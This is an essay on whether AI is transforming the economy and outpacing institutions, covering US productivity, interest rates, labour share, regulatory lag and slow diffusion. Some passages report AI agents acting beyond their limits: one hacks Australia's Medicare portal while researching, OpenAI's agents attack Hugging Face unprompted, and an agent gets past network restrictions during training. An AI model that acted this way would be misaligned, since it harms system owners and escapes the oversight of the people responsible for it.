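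The lab added measures of interest rates, energy and supply chains. Its edition of 1 July 2026 rated 12 series for the United States.

| Series | Evidence of transformation | The lab's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Growth of labour productivity | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
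| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Elevated, but not decisively outside its past range |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Still on its historical upward trend |
| Capital's share in electronics, including suppliers | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, and below an earlier peak |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
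| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Still on its historical upward trend |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral | Fluctuating around its average |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its average |

Overall, the lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". For each series, it fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates how the series might have fluctuated after 2019 if its underlying level had stayed at the trend's 2010 value. The lab calls the evidence for a transformation "strong" if the latest one-year average is higher than 95% of the simulations, and "mild" if it is higher than between 80% and 95% of them. A result of 20% or below counts as evidence against a transformation.

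The comparison starts from the 2010 level, so a series that has kept rising can be rated "strong" even if its pace has not changed recently. Both series rated "strong" fit that description. The lab chose this method because it counts a lasting trend as evidence. That makes sense for detecting a slow shift from labour to capital, which Nordhaus's model also begins with. But neither rating shows that anything sped up when AI systems became capable.

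If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 series would score "mild" or "strong" by chance, on average. Six did, and none counted against a transformation. Six is more than chance would usually produce if the series were independent, but several overlap. For example, two measure software as a share of different totals.

The supply-chain measures are the most direct check on whether machines are building machines. The lab traces a dollar spent on electronics through every supplier and adds up how much goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers. If the whole dollar went to capital, machines could in principle make more machines without human labour at any stage. Capital's share has not been rising in electronics, the industry that makes computers.

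Most of the positive ratings concern what businesses own or how they divide their income, while output and productivity have kept growing at ordinary rates. An economy might look like this before much faster growth, or when businesses are investing too much in something that will disappoint.

### American productivity in 2026

Newer figures are a little stronger. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. Output grew at a rate of 3.7%, while hours worked rose only 0.1%. These figures cover non-farm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of American GDP.

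An annual rate is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The actual increase over the three months was about 0.9%. Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. After nearly seven years of this faster growth, an hour of work produces about 5% more than it would have at the old rate.

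That improvement looks less like a break over a longer period. newmoney's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report on the same release, puts average productivity growth since 1947 at 2.2% a year, the same as the rate since 2019. This suggests that growth was unusually slow after 2007 and has now returned to normal. It is still below the 2.8% that Robert Gordon calculated for 1920 to 1970.

The table shows how long output per hour takes to double at various rates.

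| Growth a year | Where the rate comes from | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | United States, 2007–2019 | 47 years |
| 2.1% | Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 33 years |
| 2.2% | Average since 2019, and since 1947 | 32 years |
| 3.6% | Third quarter of 2026, if the pace lasted | 20 years |
| 20% | Nordhaus's boundary, applied to output per hour | 3.8 years |
| 30% | A very rapid transformation | 2.6 years |

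Davidson cites a definition of "transformative" AI under which world output would grow by 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate, and so double in under four years. American productivity has gone from growing at a rate that would double it in 47 years to one that would double it in 32. This increase matters a great deal for living standards, but it is small compared with the one that definition requires.

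The timing also makes it doubtful that AI explains much of the rise. The comparison starts in 2019, three years before chatbots became popular. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish report, gives the bureau's revised figures for annual productivity growth as 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so growth slowed while the models were improving quickly.

The improvement is also uneven across sectors. Manufacturing productivity has risen by only 0.5% a year since 2019, compared with 2.1% a year since 1987, according to the September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If AI were already replacing labour throughout production, as in Nordhaus's fast case, manufacturing productivity growth should not be so far below its long-term rate.

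### Investment, the business cycle and revisions

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argues that a major new technology lowers measured productivity before raising it. Firms first have to retrain people, reorganise work and write new software, and statisticians count little of this effort as output. He and his co-authors call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a week. It moves five of them to redesigning the work around AI, so output falls to 95 and measured productivity falls by 5%, although the five are building something valuable. Once they finish, they return to production, and each of the 100 workers now makes 1.1 units a week. Measured output rises from 95 to 110, or about 16%, although the lasting improvement is 10%. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low during the investment and too high just after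 it.

This theory can explain both why years of AI spending had little visible effect and why productivity might then surge, so neither outcome tests it very well. Economists need a separate estimate of firms' hidden investment to distinguish a firm that is preparing for higher productivity from one that is wasting money on AI.

The business cycle offers a simpler explanation of the recent productivity gains. Hiring Lab attributes them to the reversal of a slump after the pandemic. Firms hired heavily around 2022, which pushed down output per hour. Output per hour recovered when output later grew without much more hiring. This explanation fits the small rise in hours. If it is right, the extra growth should fade when the recovery is complete.

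AI could still have contributed, perhaps by letting firms avoid hiring. According to ColoradoBiz, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in one quarter of 2025, and some economists thought AI investment was raising output while hiring slowed. But by the first quarter of 2026, the rate had fallen to 0.8%. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* warns against reading much into any single quarter because the figures swing widely, although it also describes a firm pattern of gains since late 2022.

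Spending on data centres complicates the figures further. When an American builder puts up a data centre, the construction counts as output straight away, even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for the building. Once the centre is running, it also gives each worker more capital to work with. In standard growth accounting,

growth of labour productivity = growth of total factor productivity + α × growth of capital per hour

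where α is again capital's share of income. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. If α is 0.4 and capital per hour grows by 2.5% a year, labour productivity grows by one percentage point even if nobody has become more efficient.

Sceptics are right to separate these effects, but growth from extra capital shouldn't be dismissed. In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates through this kind of investment, as better computers make it worthwhile to build more computers. Continued acceleration depends on whether the new capital produces enough to pay for itself and for the next round of investment. Construction spending records only what the data centres cost, so it can't show whether they earn enough to do this.

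The official estimates also keep changing. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, but a later estimate in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* was 1.8%. The estimate for the second quarter of 2026 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. Both revisions were at least as large as the difference in productivity growth between the last two business cycles.

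The third-quarter productivity figure may rise too. On 25 November, after the productivity release, the Commerce Department raised its estimate of GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). If all the extra output came from nonfarm businesses and hours stayed the same, productivity would have grown at an annual rate of about 4.8%. Growth over the whole year would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points, to 2.4%. Revisions of this size can change the headline figure for a quarter but have much less effect on the average since 2019.

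### Why labour's share fell

Workers received 53.0% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. In Nordhaus's model, a falling labour share is one of the first signs that capital is replacing labour. The third quarter is a record low only because later data raised the second-quarter figure, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics had put at 52.8% in September. The first-quarter estimate was also revised, from 54.1% to the 53.7% reported by Quartz (2026). These revisions make the exact record uncertain, but they are much smaller than the long decline, so the downward trend is clear.

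The cause of the fall in labour's share is less clear. The share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output, so it can fall because firms need fewer workers, wages lag, or prices rise. According to the September release, labour cost per unit rose at an annual rate of 1.2% in the second quarter, while business prices rose at 7.4%. Over three months, that difference is enough to reduce labour's share from 53.7% to about 52.9%, nearly the whole fall.

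Hours worked rose slightly in the same quarter, and productivity grew at only 1.4%, as estimated at the time. Profits per unit at non-financial corporations rose at an annual rate of 43%. Labour's share therefore fell that quarter because prices rose faster than wages, and there is little sign that machines were taking over the work. A burst of inflation may be temporary, but automation would keep reducing labour's share after prices settled.

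Capital's measured share of income also includes depreciation, the cost of replacing equipment as it wears out or becomes obsolete. If firms shift investment from buildings that last for decades to computer chips that become obsolete in a few years, they must spend more of their income on replacements. Capital's measured share can then rise without the owners of capital becoming any richer.

### What interest rates imply

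Most economic statistics describe what has already happened, but interest rates also depend on what people expect. If people think they will be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, whose 2025 paper the Stanford lab cites, apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that expecting a catastrophe would also raise interest rates, because people have no reason to save for a future they don't expect to live to see.

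A standard formula connects growth and interest rates:

real interest rate = ρ + θ × expected growth of consumption

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation. Rho (ρ) measures impatience, and theta (θ) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, while expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

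Investors are rarely certain, so a more realistic case has two possible futures. In the ordinary one, consumption grows by 2% a year for ten years. In the explosive one, it grows by 2% a year for five years and then by 30% a year for five. With the same ρ and θ, a ten-year interest rate that would otherwise be 3% rises as follows.

| Probability of the explosive future | Rise in the ten-year real rate |
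|---|---|
| 10% | About 0.75 percentage points |
| 50% | About 4.5 points |
| 100% | About 13 points |

If most investors expected explosive growth within ten years, the effect on interest rates would be obvious. Using the yields on inflation-protected US government bonds, the Stanford lab found that real rates were elevated but within their normal range. These rates suggest that investors as a group don't expect explosive growth soon. However, investors could still be assigning it a 10% probability, since that would move rates by three-quarters of a point, and many other things can move them that much.

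In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* raised its rating for interest rates from neutral to mild. Government borrowing can raise rates, and so can technology companies' borrowing to build data centres, even if the data centres turn out to be useless. A rise in rates therefore does not necessarily mean that investors have changed their minds about AI.

Low interest rates are ambiguous as well. They may suggest that investors don't expect explosive growth, but a worker who expects AI to enrich shareholders and eliminate her job also has a good reason to save more, which pushes rates down. The inference from low rates to low expectations is strongest if ordinary savers expect to share in the growth. It also assumes that investors understand AI, and they could all be wrong. But an investor confident of explosive growth could profit by borrowing at today's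 low rates, so anyone who believes the market is badly mistaken has to explain why so few people with money are making that bet.

Nordhaus predicted in his 2017 draft that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. This is hard to reconcile with his own equations, in which each unit of capital produces more and more output, so its owners should earn a rising return. The Stanford lab has a better case for treating a rise in real interest rates as the warning sign.

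### Jobs and young workers

American employment figures do not yet show the technological unemployment that Vinge expected before a singularity. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* reports an unemployment rate of 4.0%, slightly lower than the month before. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 86,000, and statisticians lowered their figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. Hiring is clearly weak, but in September there were still 7.5 million vacancies, layoffs had hardly changed, and the number of people quitting had risen to 3.4 million, which usually means that workers expect to find other jobs.

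Totals like these could hide large effects on particular groups. Nordhaus gives the example of "lightning calculators", people in the nineteenth century who were well paid to add several columns of figures at once. Mechanical calculators eliminated their occupation without causing mass unemployment. In a version of his model with two kinds of workers, wages fall along with the price of computing for those whom computers can replace and rise quickly for the others.

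In a 2025 paper, "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for a similar division in American payroll records. They compared workers of different ages in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. They suggested that AI can replace a new graduate's textbook knowledge more easily than an experienced worker's practical knowledge.

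A struggling firm might stop hiring young people for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researchers also compared more and less exposed workers within the same firms, and the difference remained. They also found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks rather than to help them work. Both results make AI a more plausible cause.

Critics point to other changes at about the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back, often by not replacing junior staff. Comparing workers within a firm accounts for shocks that affect all its staff equally, but not for a decision to hire fewer junior programmers. The decline also began before AI systems could do much of a programmer's job unaided. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption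 to the labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT.

Both findings could be right, since the affected group is small. If young workers in the most exposed occupations held 1% of all jobs, a 13% fall in their employment would cut total employment by about 0.13%, and some of those workers would find jobs elsewhere.

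## Are institutions falling further behind the technology?

The American economy showed no clear break from the past in 2026, but society's control over technology, which would also weaken in a pre-singularity phase, could weaken without such a break. Societies steer a technology mainly through laws, regulators, courts and professional bodies, and many people think AI is advancing faster than these can adapt. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, quoted in Axios, wrote that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing". Writers have made the same complaint about earlier technologies for more than a century.

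### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn made the classic argument that institutions fall behind technology. He distinguished material culture, such as machines and factories, from "adaptive culture", the laws, customs and policies through which people adjust to material things. He argued that in modern times material culture usually changes first, and the old rules then fit the new conditions badly until somebody replaces them. He called this delay cultural lag.

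Ogburn tried to measure the lag for industrial accidents. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were rare, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. Machinery made accidents common, but American courts let employers avoid paying if the worker had accepted the risks of the job, been careless, or been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Ogburn estimated that industrial accidents may have killed 3,500 American men in 1870. He concluded that the country needed compulsory compensation by sometime between 1850 and 1870 but got it around 1915, about half a century late.

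The end of that period is easy to date, because no US state had a general compensation law in force before 1910 and 42 of the 48 had one by 1922. The start is a matter of judgement, since anyone who thought that employers owed injured workers nothing would have found no lag at all. Ogburn also had no accident statistics for 1870, so he applied the 1913 death rate to the 1870 workforce. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how scholars received the idea, reports that critics attacked it as subjective. The study attributes the idea's long popularity to the fact that it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, so countries with similar machines had lags of very different lengths.

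Ogburn's lag could last for decades without anybody feeling overwhelmed. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler applied a related idea to individuals, arguing that too much change in too short a time leaves them stressed and disoriented. This implies a limit to how fast people can absorb change.

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and people's routines are built around it, and changing course is expensive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says that AI regulation faced this problem in 2023 and 2024. Detailed rules would probably have missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety tests.

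Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that law and institutions adapt more slowly than technology changes. Faster technological change makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. If only two years pass between the first clear evidence of harm and the point at which a technology is too entrenched to change, a legislature that takes five years to respond will act too late.

### When does a lag grow?

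Institutions normally lag behind technology that keeps changing. William Fielding Ogburn expected new lags to appear as old ones disappeared (*William Fielding Ogburn*, History of Technology). A society could therefore always have some outdated laws without losing control of anything, whereas a pre-singularity phase requires the lags to grow.

Suppose a legislature always takes five years to respond to a technology. If the technology's capability doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run figure for AI time horizons, it doubles about nine times before each law takes effect. That number stays the same as long as the doubling time does. If the doubling time falls to 110 days, roughly the recent figure, the legislature falls further behind without getting any slower, because the same five years contain about 17 doublings.

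A lag can grow because institutions slow down or because technology speeds up. Dividing the delay by the technology's doubling time accounts for both. The absolute gain in capability during the delay is not a useful measure, because under exponential growth it gets larger each time, even if the legislature always responds within the same number of doublings.

### The AI Act and the motor car

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine providers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. At one doubling every 196 days, the length of task that AI can complete would have doubled about ten times in those five years and three months, a 900-fold increase. This estimate is cautious, because the length METR measured doubled more than nine times in the three and a half years to September 2026 alone.

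Other parts of the Act will take longer. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Some duties will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and others from August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that firms need to comply were not ready. The extra sixteen months lengthen this lag by about four doublings at the recent rate.

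The comparison is incomplete, because a doubling of the time horizon does not double the danger or the number of rules a society needs. Lawmakers also used some of the time to catch up, adding separate rules for general-purpose models that the 2021 proposal lacked. The power to fine came less than four years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the fines, and companies could prepare for them even earlier.

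Regulation lagged older technologies by many more years. Ford introduced the Model T, which made driving a mass activity, in 1908, but Congress didn't pass the first major federal law on the safety of car design until 1966, 58 years later. The EU's lag was less than a tenth as long.

The difference almost disappears when measured in doublings. Americans had registered roughly 200,000 cars in 1908 and about 78 million by 1966, an increase of nearly nine doublings. The close match is partly luck, because the number of cars on the road and the length of tasks AI can do are different kinds of quantity. Still, lawmakers have previously let a technology grow several-hundred-fold. This led to a great many deaths that better rules could have prevented, but not to a loss of control over cars.

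Neither case is typical. States set speed limits and licensed drivers long before 1966, and in 1946, one year after Hiroshima, Congress created a commission to control atomic energy. Anyone can make institutions seem to be getting slower or faster by choosing the right examples. To find a trend, researchers would have to choose the technologies, and a rule for dating when each one needed a law, before looking at how long each law took.

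### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. All dates in the table are in Australian time.

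| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
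| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |

TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) counts 84 days from the breach to the notification because it uses the US date for the breach, 18 June. The gap is 83 days when both events are dated in the same time zone.

Most of the delay occurred before anyone knew about the breach. OpenAI found it only when its staff reviewed what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had also missed it, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why.

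OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the government. It attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the news to a mailbox for public tip-offs, where the email went unread for a day and a half. Legislation could shorten the delay in reporting. Anthropic has proposed a federal framework that would require developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened the first 54 days.

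The attack on Hugging Face in July came to light much sooner. OpenAI traced the attack of 11–13 July to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, but when no victim notices, discovery depends on the developer reading its own records, which agents can produce much faster than people can read. The delay in discovery will grow with the number of agents unless developers also automate the monitoring.

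The harm in Australia was small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, whereas a 2022 breach at the phone company Optus affected 9.5 million customers. A single incident can't establish a trend, and Information Age describes this one as the first of its kind in the country. It is still a clear example of weak control, because the developer went almost two months without knowing what its system had done. The government has since set up a taskforce and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

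### Proofs too long to read

AI has also strained the institutions mathematicians use to decide which results to trust and whom to credit. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that mathematicians were struggling to keep up with so many claims. A specialist who spent a month on each would need 60 years to referee the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October.

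Referees have struggled to check computer-assisted proofs before. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Much of the proof consisted of computer calculations. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. In 2014 Hales and his colleagues completed a version that a computer could verify from start to finish.

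The Lean community accepted the Riemann proof as correct in one day, although it was far longer than Hales's proof, which took sixteen years to be accepted. Mathematicians had spent years building the software and had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in advance, so part of the institution had adapted before the technology arrived. Ogburn thought this was possible but would take an unusual degree of planning.

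This success covers only proofs that somebody has put into a form a computer can check. It doesn't help people understand the arguments or decide who deserves credit. Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by the same route he and Levent Alpöge had been following with AI tools. Others accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its products, which the company strongly denies. If machines keep producing correct proofs faster than people can explain them, the backlog of results known to be true but poorly understood will grow.

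### Developers on the problem of pace

Some of the strongest claims that society can't keep up come from AI developers. In July they raised the matter in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei argued in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) gives his two reasons, that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He added that developers still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside their models.

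Amodei was less convinced of the value of slowing down in 2023. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026), he thought models were then too limited for researchers to learn much about deception or loss of control by studying them. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, since a pause then would have gained time but little knowledge. Now that models show some of these behaviours, he thinks an extra year or two would be especially valuable.

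Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, went further on 22 November, writing that AI could accelerate nearly every field at a pace people can neither understand nor monitor, according to Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*. He reasoned that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models that can help prove the hypothesis should soon be able to automate the research. That inference is weak, because the value of a research programme is much harder to check than a proof.

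Wang's November essay changed his emphasis. In September, he and Mark Zuckerberg had argued that laboratories should keep advancing while strengthening their safeguards, as Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* reports. But Wang had already called a race towards recursive self-improvement one of the riskiest paths to losing control. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) notes that the essay did not say what the industry should do differently.

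Expansión also reports a more concrete proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He suggested that laboratories agree on common limits to development based on how well researchers can understand and supervise their models. This would tie the pace of development to how far oversight lags behind the technology. Applying such limits would require measuring understanding, which is much harder than measuring capability. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, the measure OpenAI has offered so far is how well its base models predict text, so it tracks only capability.

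Critics see self-interest in these appeals. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply, and that some of the outside evaluators Amodei favours have ties to his company. This objection matters for deciding who should write the rules, but it doesn't show that the developers are wrong about the pace. Although developers know more than anyone else about unreleased models, their commercial interest makes their statements weaker evidence than a dated record such as the one from Australia.

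### How quickly people can stop

Gary Marcus complained in the summer that AI companies could stop but didn't. Within weeks, some of them stopped, at least for a while.

| When | What the company did |
|---|---|
| August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused riskier training environments for several weeks |
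| September | OpenAI paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models, then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's September pause shows that a company can react faster than any legislature. Press Trust of India reported that the pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent got past network restrictions during training, and OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September. The pause was also short. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* records that OpenAI had released the next version, Astra 6.2, by late November.

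Outsiders find it hard to tell a safety measure from an ordinary delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's November announcement, quotes a critic who thinks the company missed its schedule and presented the failure as restraint. Anthropic had already disclosed the postponement in its share prospectus in October, describing it as a way to protect the model from theft. Amodei says the company is using the time for security as well as alignment, so both purposes could be genuine.

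The same announcement included a rule that could matter more than any single pause. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help with research on its successors, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

A legally required wait between generations of AI systems might prevent runaway acceleration. Suppose that AI systems build their own successors and that successive generations take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. Infinitely many generations would then fit into 24 months. If the law adds a three-month wait to each one, they take 15 months, 9, 6, 4.5 and so on, and only two fit into the same period. Every generation then takes at least three months, so infinitely many can't fit into a finite time. This speed limit could still fail if each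 generation improved by more than the last, if older models kept doing the research during the wait, or if developers in other countries ignored the law.

Competition law complicates voluntary agreements to hold back a product, because rivals who make them may look like a cartel. Amodei has asked the American government for an exemption, and lawyers are already advising companies on the problem in articles such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Ogburn also noticed that a rule that works well in most of the economy is hard to change for the one industry where it causes trouble.

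### Fast governments and weak powers

Governments have sometimes moved quickly as well. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. California's SB 53, which makes developers publish their safety procedures, was introduced and became law in 2025. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and in May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which adds audits by outside firms. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #170*, the White House postponed a federal executive order on AI that same week. By June, however, Amodei was welcoming one.

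These measures came within a few years of the technology, whereas American workers waited half a century for accident compensation. But the measures mostly produce information. The British institute tests models and publishes results, and the state laws rely mainly on disclosure and audits. Measures that would let officials block a dangerous model have taken longer, and the United States has not passed them. Governments found it easiest to act quickly when doing so took little power away from anyone. Amodei wrote in June that even the new policies were at least a year behind AI.

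Workers' compensation is a more hopeful precedent. After decades of almost no change, five states had laws in force by the start of 1912, and 40 did by 1920. Once one version had survived in the courts, other states could copy it. If California's law becomes a model in the same way, the lag in the rest of the country could shrink quickly, and the slow period before 2025 would be a poor guide to what follows.

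### Slowness on purpose

Some delays are deliberate. Amodei would like Congress to act faster, but he grants that legislation is often slow for good reasons, since governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not award its prize until a published solution has survived at least two years of scrutiny and won general acceptance. Neither delay shows that an institution is failing, but a fixed wait matters more as technology speeds up because more happens during it.

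Institutions that lag behind technology may delay useful products as well as reduce safety. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the American or European approval system, and Amodei expects AI to produce more drug candidates than regulators can handle. He therefore wants regulators to approve medicines faster, though he also wants them to examine AI models more strictly. People who call for institutions to "catch up" may want either more or less control over a technology.

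Lawmakers can also write rules that don't need an update for each new model. Anthropic's proposed framework applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, among other conditions. If software efficiency triples every year, a model that needs that much computing today could be trained with a twenty-seventh of it in three years, which would put it below the threshold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants a review of the criteria at least once a year and an eventual switch to thresholds based on what a model can do.

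A general principle lasts longer than a rule written for a particular technology. Australian law prohibited people from breaking into computer systems before any AI agent could do it, but applying that prohibition to the Medicare breach is not straightforward. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the incident raised questions about whether anyone had broken the law, and the taskforce will consider whether the existing rules suit "a world where we have an emerging AI capability".

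The negligence law that failed injured American workers was also a general principle. It required courts to find whoever was at fault and make them pay, which worked when a neighbour's bull escaped but much less well when a machine crushed a hand and nobody in particular was to blame. Although the principle never expired and legislators kept amending it for decades, insurers in New York in the early 1900s paid out on only about one in eight of the injuries that employers reported.

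## Why does everyday life still look much the same?

American states took half a century to replace the law on factory accidents, and factory owners took nearly as long to make good use of electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electric power did little for productivity for almost forty years. Many owners simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

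Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will transform the economy and society, but over decades. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the term includes technologies with large effects. Theirs is the strongest case for continuity because it accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, and argues that other factors determine how quickly daily life changes.

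### From a new method to a new routine

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation, or application, turns those methods into products. Diffusion begins when individuals and firms start using the products, and continues as organisations, laws and habits adjust to them. In a World Bank talk of the same title, Narayanan described how to measure each stage and what slows it down.

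| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Application | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Capable models can still be unreliable |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn and to change habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Firms must reorganise, and laws and norms must change |

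People who disagree about the singularity are often looking at different rows. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says "the threshold has clearly been crossed", after ten days in November that produced the Riemann proof and a series of other results. A 16-year-old solved some combinatorial conjectures with an AI system she ran from her laptop. These achievements belong in the first row. Mathematics can move that fast because a proof is complete once somebody has checked it, and no hospital or factory has to change first.

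Most products have to pass through every stage of development. Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug and eight to test and approve it. If AI cut discovery to a single day, making it more than a thousand times faster, patients would still wait eight years, which is only a third less than the original twelve.

### What slows the later stages

Safety limits how quickly AI can learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive on more difficult roads and collect more useful data. This has taken over two decades because engineers had to make each version safe before trying it more widely. Cars also need experience of rare events, such as Prospect's example of a box falling off a lorry. Prospect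 also reports that systems for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often fail when hospitals try to use them.

Organisations are slow because much of what their staff know is unwritten. A model can't learn it from documents, and what it learns in one firm may not apply in the next. Narayanan's favourite example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. Employment in the field is now projected to grow for decades, although Narayanan says nobody seems to have identified an ability in which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a set of tasks. If so, even a complete list of the tasks AI can do would be a poor guide to which jobs will disappear.

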